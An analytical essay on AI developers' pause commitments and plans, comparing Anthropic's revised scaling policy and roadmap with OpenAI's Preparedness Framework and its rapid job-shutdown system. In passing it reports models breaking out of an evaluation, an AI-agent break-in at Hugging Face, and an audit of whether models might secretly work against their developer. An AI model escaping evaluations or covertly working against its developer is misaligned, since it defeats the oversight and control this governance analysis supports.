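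Well before the 2026 rewrite, one forum commenter argued that the policy had never strictly required Anthropic to pause until its safeguards were good enough. The commenter didn't expect Anthropic to pause, and thought many employees hadn't considered the question and wrongly believed the company would be much more cautious. The commenter also thought such caution would be unwise given who Anthropic's rivals were, and considered most of their policies worse.

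Some employees gave a stronger impression. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic telling a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who questioned Anthropic staff about the policy over several years, says they told him more than a dozen times that it was a commitment the company could not back out of later.

### What version 3.0 still promises

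Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved the most demanding safeguards, including security against leading state hackers, into the second group. It stopped promising to pause whenever its own safeguards fell short, and the policy no longer includes the promise to plan for a pause.

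Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic did not think this situation had arisen yet, but wanted to prepare for it.

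An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay development and release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, if necessary, while it believes it has a significant lead |
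| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To reduce risk at least as much as those competitors do | Yes, if necessary, until it has caught up with them |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first row is a promise to use up a lead, but "highly capable" is a demanding condition. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, a model could meet it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. At double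 speed, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Even if she is right, neither of the first two rows clearly applies. Leads often last only a few months, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no rival will catch up soon. No one has shown that all its rivals can make a strong argument for their own safety, either.

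The table therefore leaves out the most likely situation, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic has not promised to delay then, but it would have to explain in a published Risk Report why it was going ahead. If its justification depended heavily on what rivals were doing, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would both have to approve the report. These requirements are a real check on the decision to go ahead, but they don't prepare anyone to stop.

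In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. It appears to have used that freedom in its November delay.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who in 2023 had hoped that conditional rules would win broad agreement, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He wanted such policies to push developers into building safeguards, to test rules that governments could adopt, and to build agreement about the risks, and he has said that a voluntary pause by one company was never a main aim. He wishes the first version had not given such a strong impression that Anthropic would pause on its own.

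Karnofsky's main complaint is that the old policy required things Anthropic couldn't do in time. The policy's next levels seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down nearly as much. He thought either would be a mistake for Anthropic.

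A requirement like that also gives a company's staff a strong incentive to judge that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, since declaring that it has would halt the company. Williams and Freund accept that this could give a misleading picture of the danger.

Karnofsky's best example is about biological weapons. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concluded that he had been wrong to imagine a single line that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough to convince everyone else.

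This complicates the case for triggers that take effect when a company "cannot rule out" a danger, because a trigger that is sensible for a minor precaution can be hard to sustain for a long pause. OpenAI lost some time and convenience when it tightened its controls on that basis in August 2026. A company that halted training until the doubt was resolved might have to wait a year, and would have little evidence to show a sceptical government.

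Karnofsky also expected that a company pausing alone would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals to raise money and hire. Nine months after he wrote that, Anthropic delayed its pretraining run, and OpenAI answered the same day with proposals for limits of its own. That seems a better reception than he feared, but the break-in at Hugging Face had changed the politics by then, and the six-week delay was much shorter than the years he had in mind. He also accepted that a pause by one company might be right in future. He has a private document on when he thinks one would be called for, and has said he may publish a version of it. Outsiders would probably learn more about Anthropic's readiness to stop from that version than from the policy.

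### Trust and triage

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later came to favor it. As they see it, Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and offer something else. They prefer the third, and they value the Risk Reports because these also cover models available only to staff. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more transparent.

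Chris Painter of METR, quoted by thezvi, gave a bleaker reading. He said Anthropic believed it had to shift its safety plans into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. He liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. That is a serious problem for pause planning, since staff can't begin their pause roles until somebody decides the pause has started.

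Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep its old promises, and that it was better to do so before breaking one in practice. He still holds the company responsible for breaking them. People had chosen jobs and decided how much to support Anthropic partly because of what its staff had told them. Habryka agrees on both points and calls the old policy unworkable. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers version 3.0 an improvement, concedes that he and others showed poor judgement in making the early commitments sound ironclad.

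A company known to revise its promises will find it harder to persuade rivals that it has really paused development. Evaluators embedded in the company could make up for some of the lost trust.

Mowshowitz also promised to say publicly that his pessimism had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and significantly hurt itself by doing so. The November delay is a step towards that, but it probably doesn't qualify, because it held up only one training run for six weeks while other research continued.

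### The roadmap's record

In place of the old required safeguards, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments" but public targets against which it will openly grade its progress. It hopes that the embarrassment of missing them will make departments with other priorities cooperate. This is where the goals stood after the update of 19 October 2026, according to the roadmap and Anthropic's archive of earlier versions:

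| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how keeping customer data for longer could improve safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March; Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal |
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met by 2 April |
| First phase of the isolated-network project | 15 May 2026 | Delayed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype to verify which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
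| Policy proposals for managing AI risk across the industry | 1 July 2026 | Declared met on 8 July |
| Automated attacks on its own safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Met early, on 6 October |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution (alignment) | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks by users | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central, AI-searched records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
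| Broad hardening of security | 1 July 2027 | Open; widened on 19 October |
| Proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Added on 19 October |
| Framework for the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Added on 19 October |

Anthropic says it met six of the seven goals it has closed. The company chose the goals and judged the results itself, which Williams and Freund call "grading its own homework".

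Much of the list would be useful in a pause, including the central records and the automated attacks on safeguards. But the roadmap has no goal for a pause itself. It doesn't cover who would order one, which projects staff would join, what they would work on first or what would allow training to resume. The public version omits some material that all full-time employees can read, so the internal version may include more on this.

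### The retired alignment goal

Since 19 October the roadmap has also had no dated goal for alignment. The retired goal concerned Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic had promised to keep the public version current and to check a representative sample of its later-stage training data and rewards against it. It had also promised to assess its models' behaviour, partly with interpretability tools, and to test its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned.

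Anthropic says it did most of this. It kept the document up to date and included interpretability evidence in all its recent system cards (the safety reports published with new models). It tested its alignment arguments on misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. The check on training data found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later repeat found nothing either. Anthropic says it is retiring the goal while it reflects on which goals would most help alignment. It still plans to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version.

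This explanation is plausible, and the summer's incidents suggest that the goal was poorly chosen. A second check on training data would not have stopped reviewers from dismissing genuine warnings, and the alignment assessments that the goal required still did not reveal how severe the misalignment was.

Even so, the gap is awkward because six weeks after retiring the goal, Anthropic delayed its next model partly because it wanted better alignment, and it had no public target against which anyone could measure the improvement. The roadmap still lists systematic alignment audits among the things Anthropic expects to have in place by the time AI can automate research, possibly in early 2027, but that expectation has no deadline of its own.

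### Which prepares a company better

Dated goals have the better record of getting particular jobs done. Somebody can take responsibility for a goal, finish it early or explain why it is late. Anthropic does not appear to have published any plan under its 2023 promise, which set no deadline, so outsiders could never have said the planning was overdue. Goals also suit work that must start long before it is needed.

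A promise to pause has a different advantage in that it makes the company consider what happens if the work isn't finished. Anthropic's deadline for hardening its security is July 2027, but automated research could arrive months earlier. That gap could have forced Anthropic to stop training under the old policy, while the new one allows it to continue as the security team catches up.

Karnofsky's own evidence partly supports the old approach. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks for biological weapons without something very like the original policy. The work needed help from teams with other priorities, including those that run the models, handle customers' complaints and deal with outside partners. Those teams cooperated while Anthropic was still saying it would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Karnofsky thinks the target worked because it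 was ambitious but achievable. The threat of a pause may have helped too, and one case isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Dated goals seem to prepare a company better, but only for the work they name. They are also easy to displace, as happened in May when Anthropic moved people off the isolated-network project. Williams and Freund suggest that the company commit to a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its goals, which would make them harder to displace.

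Anthropic could also give the 2023 promise a date. For example, it could promise that by 1 April 2027 it will publish who may stop each kind of work, give every pretraining engineer a role in a pause and complete one unannounced exercise. Most of Karnofsky's objections wouldn't apply, because this goal is achievable and doesn't oblige the company to stop at a threshold it may later regret. These steps would require few resources compared with the security work already on the list, and outsiders could check in April whether Anthropic had completed them.

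## What other developers have published, and whether the plans are thin

Other developers have also promised to stop under certain conditions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists halting development among the features that safety frameworks share, if a dangerous capability appears before the company has protections ready. But such a clause doesn't show whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has decided what its researchers would do during a halt.

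In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, telling OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause and citing their earlier promises. He argued that AI had reached the kind of critical threshold those promises described. *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces the letter. The letter quotes Meta as saying in 2025 that if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the danger could not be mitigated, "we will stop development". OpenAI had promised that year to halt development at its own critical threshold until it had strong safeguards. For Anthropic, Sanders quoted the 2023 promise, which the company had dropped in February.

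Meta's sentence is weaker than it sounds. It applies only if the danger can't be mitigated, and a company that expects to find a fix next month can always say the danger can be. The sentence also leaves open who decides whether mitigation is possible.

### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, tracks three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

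On a literal reading, the halt ends once somebody has written the standard. Other passages require the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk while development continues, so a document alone shouldn't be enough. But the framework leaves OpenAI to work out what is sufficient in each case. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, similarly finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse at the lower, High level.

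The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group gives advice, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can act without it. The board can reverse a decision. These rules don't make a restart harder to order than a stop, so one person could order both unless the board intervened.

OpenAI may also loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to admit the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but a careless release by a rival during a pause could still weaken OpenAI's requirements for restarting.

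The framework comes closest to planning ahead in its section on AI self-improvement. In that section, a model reaches the High level when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI says the Critical level will require large investments in safety research, operations and security, and that it will need to have made significant progress on these by the time a model reaches High. OpenAI therefore recognises that some preparations take a long time. But the only safeguards the framework requires at High are security controls, and it names no research projects, staff numbers or computing budget.

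The early work matters because one of the two signs of the Critical level takes months to confirm. That sign is a generation's worth of improvement in OpenAI's models, made in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks instead of 20, for example) and sustained for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would train about three generations before it could confirm the sign, the equivalent of 60 weeks of progress at the 2024 rate. A company that waited for this sign before preparing would have very little time left. The other sign, an AI research scientist better than any human, might appear sooner.

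The 2025 version also lowered the priority of safety drills. OpenAI preferred to attack its own safeguards continuously, which it considered more durable. That is probably a better way to test a filter or a monitor, but it doesn't show whether an engineer can move from a training team to useful security work within a day.

### A framework older than the pauses

In the same document, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way and that most of the existing text dated from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. In its 28 September proposal for safety cases, OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The company does not appear to have published a new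 version by early December, nearly 20 months after the last one.

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit legal requirements such as those in California and the European Union. But OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. For now, readers have to piece together the company's approach to pausing from the Preparedness Framework and a series of blog posts.

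The posts and interviews are more informative about how a pause works. In August, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not resume their paused jobs until the training runs met the new requirements, "as long as it takes to get there" (quoted in BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). This is the right kind of restart rule because it depends on finishing the work, not on a date. But its value depends on how demanding the requirements are, and it covers only what researchers can't do in the meantime.

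Greg Brockman said OpenAI had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint so that the engineers could help secure its systems, according to BusinessToday's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. That is a serious reassignment, but it would be more useful to know how many people moved and how long they took to get started, since a quarter of the projects could involve much more or much less than a quarter of the staff.

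OpenAI has also made it faster to stop a model. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that a system called the Control Room can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It is built into the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't have to build their own off switches. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a dangerous job should stop within about 61 minutes.

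In November, OpenAI said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It also said that it pauses internal training when it needs more time to meet its standards. OpenAI therefore has a much better system for deciding whether work may continue than it had in April 2025. It has published far less about what its safety researchers would do with the extra time.

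### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused, so readers can compare their documents with what they did. In this table, a dated commitment, unlike a mention, has a public deadline. "Nothing found" means the company's safety framework and its accounts of its pauses don't appear to cover the subject.

| Preparation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | Mention: expects to carry out systematic alignment audits | Mention: general aims for alignment research |
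| Evaluation and restart criteria | Dated commitment for one testing tool, met in October 2026; mention of restart conditions | Mention: safety documentation before a frontier RL run continues |
| Security | Dated commitment: most planned improvements by 1 July 2027 | Mention: no live internet access in frontier training until safeguards improve |
| Authority and staff | Mention: the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some decisions to go ahead | Mention: the chief executive decides, the board can reverse, and teams on call can stop a job |
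| Money | Mention: the prospectus warns that pauses could delay revenue | Nothing found |
| Government contacts | Dated commitments: policy proposals by 15 December 2026 and 15 January 2027 | Mention: a proposal for shared limits on AI |

Anthropic has more deadlines, but none is for a plan to pause. Its entry on restart criteria is the most revealing because the company described them during a pause. WPXI reports that Anthropic will end its pretraining delay only when it is satisfied with its safety progress. The testing tool can show whether one kind of safeguard has improved, but nobody outside the company knows what result would satisfy it overall.

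OpenAI's entry on authority and staff has the opposite strength. Its emergency rules name the teams that get the alert, set them a time limit and require them to stop if in doubt. An engineer on duty would know what to do in the first hour, but the rules are much less helpful to a researcher whose project has stopped for six weeks.

The gap in funding plans matters because OpenAI, as A News reports, cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as an argument for common standards. That is a good reason to want rivals to pause too, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI would pay for a pause they refused to join. Anthropic has at least warned its investors, though the warning doesn't amount to a funding plan.

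### What the critics ask for

Nolan reports that Steven Adler called the summer's slowdowns a good first step but still wanted predictable, verifiable pacing and serious preventative controls.

The 2026 pauses mostly fail his test of predictability. A reader of OpenAI's framework could have foreseen special restrictions on Astra once it approached the Critical level, but not the pauses that followed the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI said in August that it needed to go beyond the framework. Anthropic's policy didn't require its November delay either. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the summer pauses but added, "Next time let's do it proactively".

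Anthropic's November delay was proactive, and its 14-day wait is predictable because it applies to every model that advances the frontier. But outsiders can't verify the dates of the delay, as Tech Trenches points out. OpenAI has a similar problem with the figures it published on how well its models predict text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders can't check them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such figures are hard to compare between companies.

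OpenAI has probably made the most progress on Adler's other demand. Since he spoke, it has cut frontier training off from the live internet and tested its defences with teams of agents. He might still want proof that the new controls work, since outside reviewers have not confirmed the latest repairs.

Lifland applies the word "nebulous" only to the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research, but it also seems fair for much of what OpenAI has published. In August the company listed aims such as rewarding models more accurately and training them to be honest about their actions. It named no project leads, deadlines or amounts of computing power. Its security plans were more specific, and it expected AI models to do most of its security work soon.

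Individual researchers have been more concrete. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed the employees' letter on pacing, listed what he would like to do if AI development slowed down. He wants much better interpretability, a science of how AI behaviour develops, and stronger ways to control models. He would also investigate individual cases of bad behaviour in depth with outside auditors, and give those auditors plenty of practice before they are needed. The list is useful, but it comes from one employee, and somebody would still have to turn its subjects into projects.

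### A company that expects to pause

A forum post sets a more demanding standard than Adler does. It lists what a frontier developer would have to do to earn the author's support, but doesn't assess any real company. One suggestion is to tell every new employee that the company's default plan is to pause at some point, and that their shares may lose much of their value when it does.

The author isn't against frontier companies in principle. Understanding how training shapes behaviour may require many training runs, and a company with its own models can vary one step of training at a time. The author's example is that models from different companies nearly all name the octopus as their favourite animal, and nobody can yet say where in training this comes from. Better answers to such questions might also persuade governments to act. But the author thinks a company that adds to the race to get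 those answers should be openly preparing to stop.

Telling recruits about a pause takes almost no effort, and it would reduce the risk of a staff revolt later, because people who would hate to stop might choose another employer. It would also make the company's intentions easier to check, since thousands of people would remember what they had heard on their first day. A developer could tell recruits this without saying when it expected to stop, which would be sensitive information for a publicly traded company.

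One participant in the discussion thought all the leading companies would clearly fail all of the author's tests, except that Anthropic might argue for partial credit on a few. The author doesn't want to give partial credit, because the tests are minimum conditions and a company that fails them still falls short even if others do much worse.

Readers disagreed about whether the company should also plan how to use the pause. One wanted a company near its pause criteria to put more than 10% of its effort into safety and to plan for the pause every day. Another thought this was too much to expect of a frontier developer, which would have a culture of building bigger models and contracts that would make it rich if it resumed. This reader thought the company should help bring about and maintain a long pause, and leave most of the research to others.

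The answer depends on the length of the pause. Outsiders can't organise in six weeks, and the developer's own researchers already know the models and have access to them. In a pause of several years, the doubts about the company's incentives matter much more, and its researchers could move to institutions with less to gain from a restart. One reader thought a company preparing for a pause that long should be willing to dismiss three-quarters of its staff and support itself by running other people's open models. None of the 2026 pauses required anything like that.

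### Plans that may exist in private

The companies could reply that they may have unpublished plans, and there are good reasons to keep parts of a plan private. An attacker could use a list of the people who can halt a training run to choose whom to deceive. A rival that knew a company could stop for only six weeks would know how long to hold out. Anthropic already keeps some of its roadmap from the public for security reasons, and one of its employees said in 2023 that the company had discussed what it would do in a pause.

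The need for secrecy is a better explanation for leaving details out of a published pause plan than for publishing nothing. A developer could say that every pretraining engineer has a role in a pause without naming anyone, or that an outside reviewer has approved its restart criteria without publishing the criteria. OpenAI has disclosed how quickly it can shut down a research job, which is at least as sensitive as either statement.

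The companies can also point out that they paused without published plans. Tech Trenches notes another case, which Amodei disclosed in October. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and he thought this had probably given up much of a several-month lead. These decisions are good evidence that both companies will accept some commercial loss. They are weaker evidence of readiness, because a badly prepared company can also stop, and the value of stopping depends on how much useful work the company does afterwards.

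A further defence is that the real trigger may not match any plan. OpenAI's framework required it to halt when a model became too capable, but the biggest disruption of the summer began when models broke out of an evaluation. The forum post's author is sympathetic to this argument. People inside a company will know much more about the situation than outsiders, so the author wouldn't withhold support just because they spent a pause differently than a critic would have. The author would still insist on a few visible commitments that don't depend on the details.

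Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends thin documents more generally. He compares companies' if-then commitments to an early version of a software product, which a company releases before it is polished and then improves as problems appear. Rigorous research could take decades, so he suggests that critics focus less on a lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually answers them.

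By that standard, OpenAI's framework looks worse than its practice. The company learned a lot from its pauses and changed its systems within weeks, but it hasn't updated the document that sets out when to halt since April 2025. Anthropic has revised its policy often, but one revision removed its promise to plan for a pause, so frequent changes aren't always improvements. Karnofsky's point about open questions is more helpful. A company could publish its unanswered questions about pausing, with a date for each answer, without revealing anything a thief or rival could use.

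### Telling a private plan from a missing one

A company's assurance that it has a plan is weak evidence, because a company without one might well say the same. For illustration, if there is a 50% chance that a company has a workable plan, and 90% of companies with one would say they have it, as would 70% of companies without one, the assurance raises the chance to only 56% (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35)). Good evidence has to be something an unprepared company would struggle to produce, such as a pass in a surprise exercise with an outside observer. If, again for illustration, companies with a plan pass 90% of the time and companies without one pass 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance from 50% to 82% (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10)).

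A company could also prove that its plan is older than the pause. Before the pause starts, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. If it released the document when the pause ended, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the text hadn't changed, though this wouldn't show whether the plan was any good.

The first days of a real pause also show how much a developer had prepared. If people already have roles assigned, they should move almost immediately. Anthropic disclosed a delay in pretraining on 26 October, and 35 days later more than 100 people were still moving to safety and security work. Dozens had moved before them, so they may have been following a schedule, but it doesn't look as if everyone already knew where to go. OpenAI published its early guidelines for safety cases on 28 September, three days before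 it resumed training, so it probably hadn't finished its restart criteria in advance.

Employees probably know more than outsiders can learn from these dates. OpenAI's framework lets them ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. In August, *The Pacing of the Frontier* said that its author would not be comfortable helping OpenAI to resume capabilities work without assurances "well beyond what we have seen in public". Someone considering a job there could ask for such assurances and ask what the job would become in a pause. If the interviewer has no answer, OpenAI either has no plan or hasn't shared it with the people who would carry it out.

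Embedded evaluators could determine whether a developer's plan is thin without making it public. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Thezvi considers them good choices but says their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI would suit a question about planning. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. If Apollo asked to see a pause plan, it could therefore report that the plan exists or that OpenAI would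 not confirm that it does.

Apollo has agreed to assess claims about whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Those claims don't cover pause planning. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months, so if the work began when OpenAI signed the agreement, it will end around the middle of March 2027. Also assessing whether staff, projects and restart criteria are ready for a pause would take a small part of that time.
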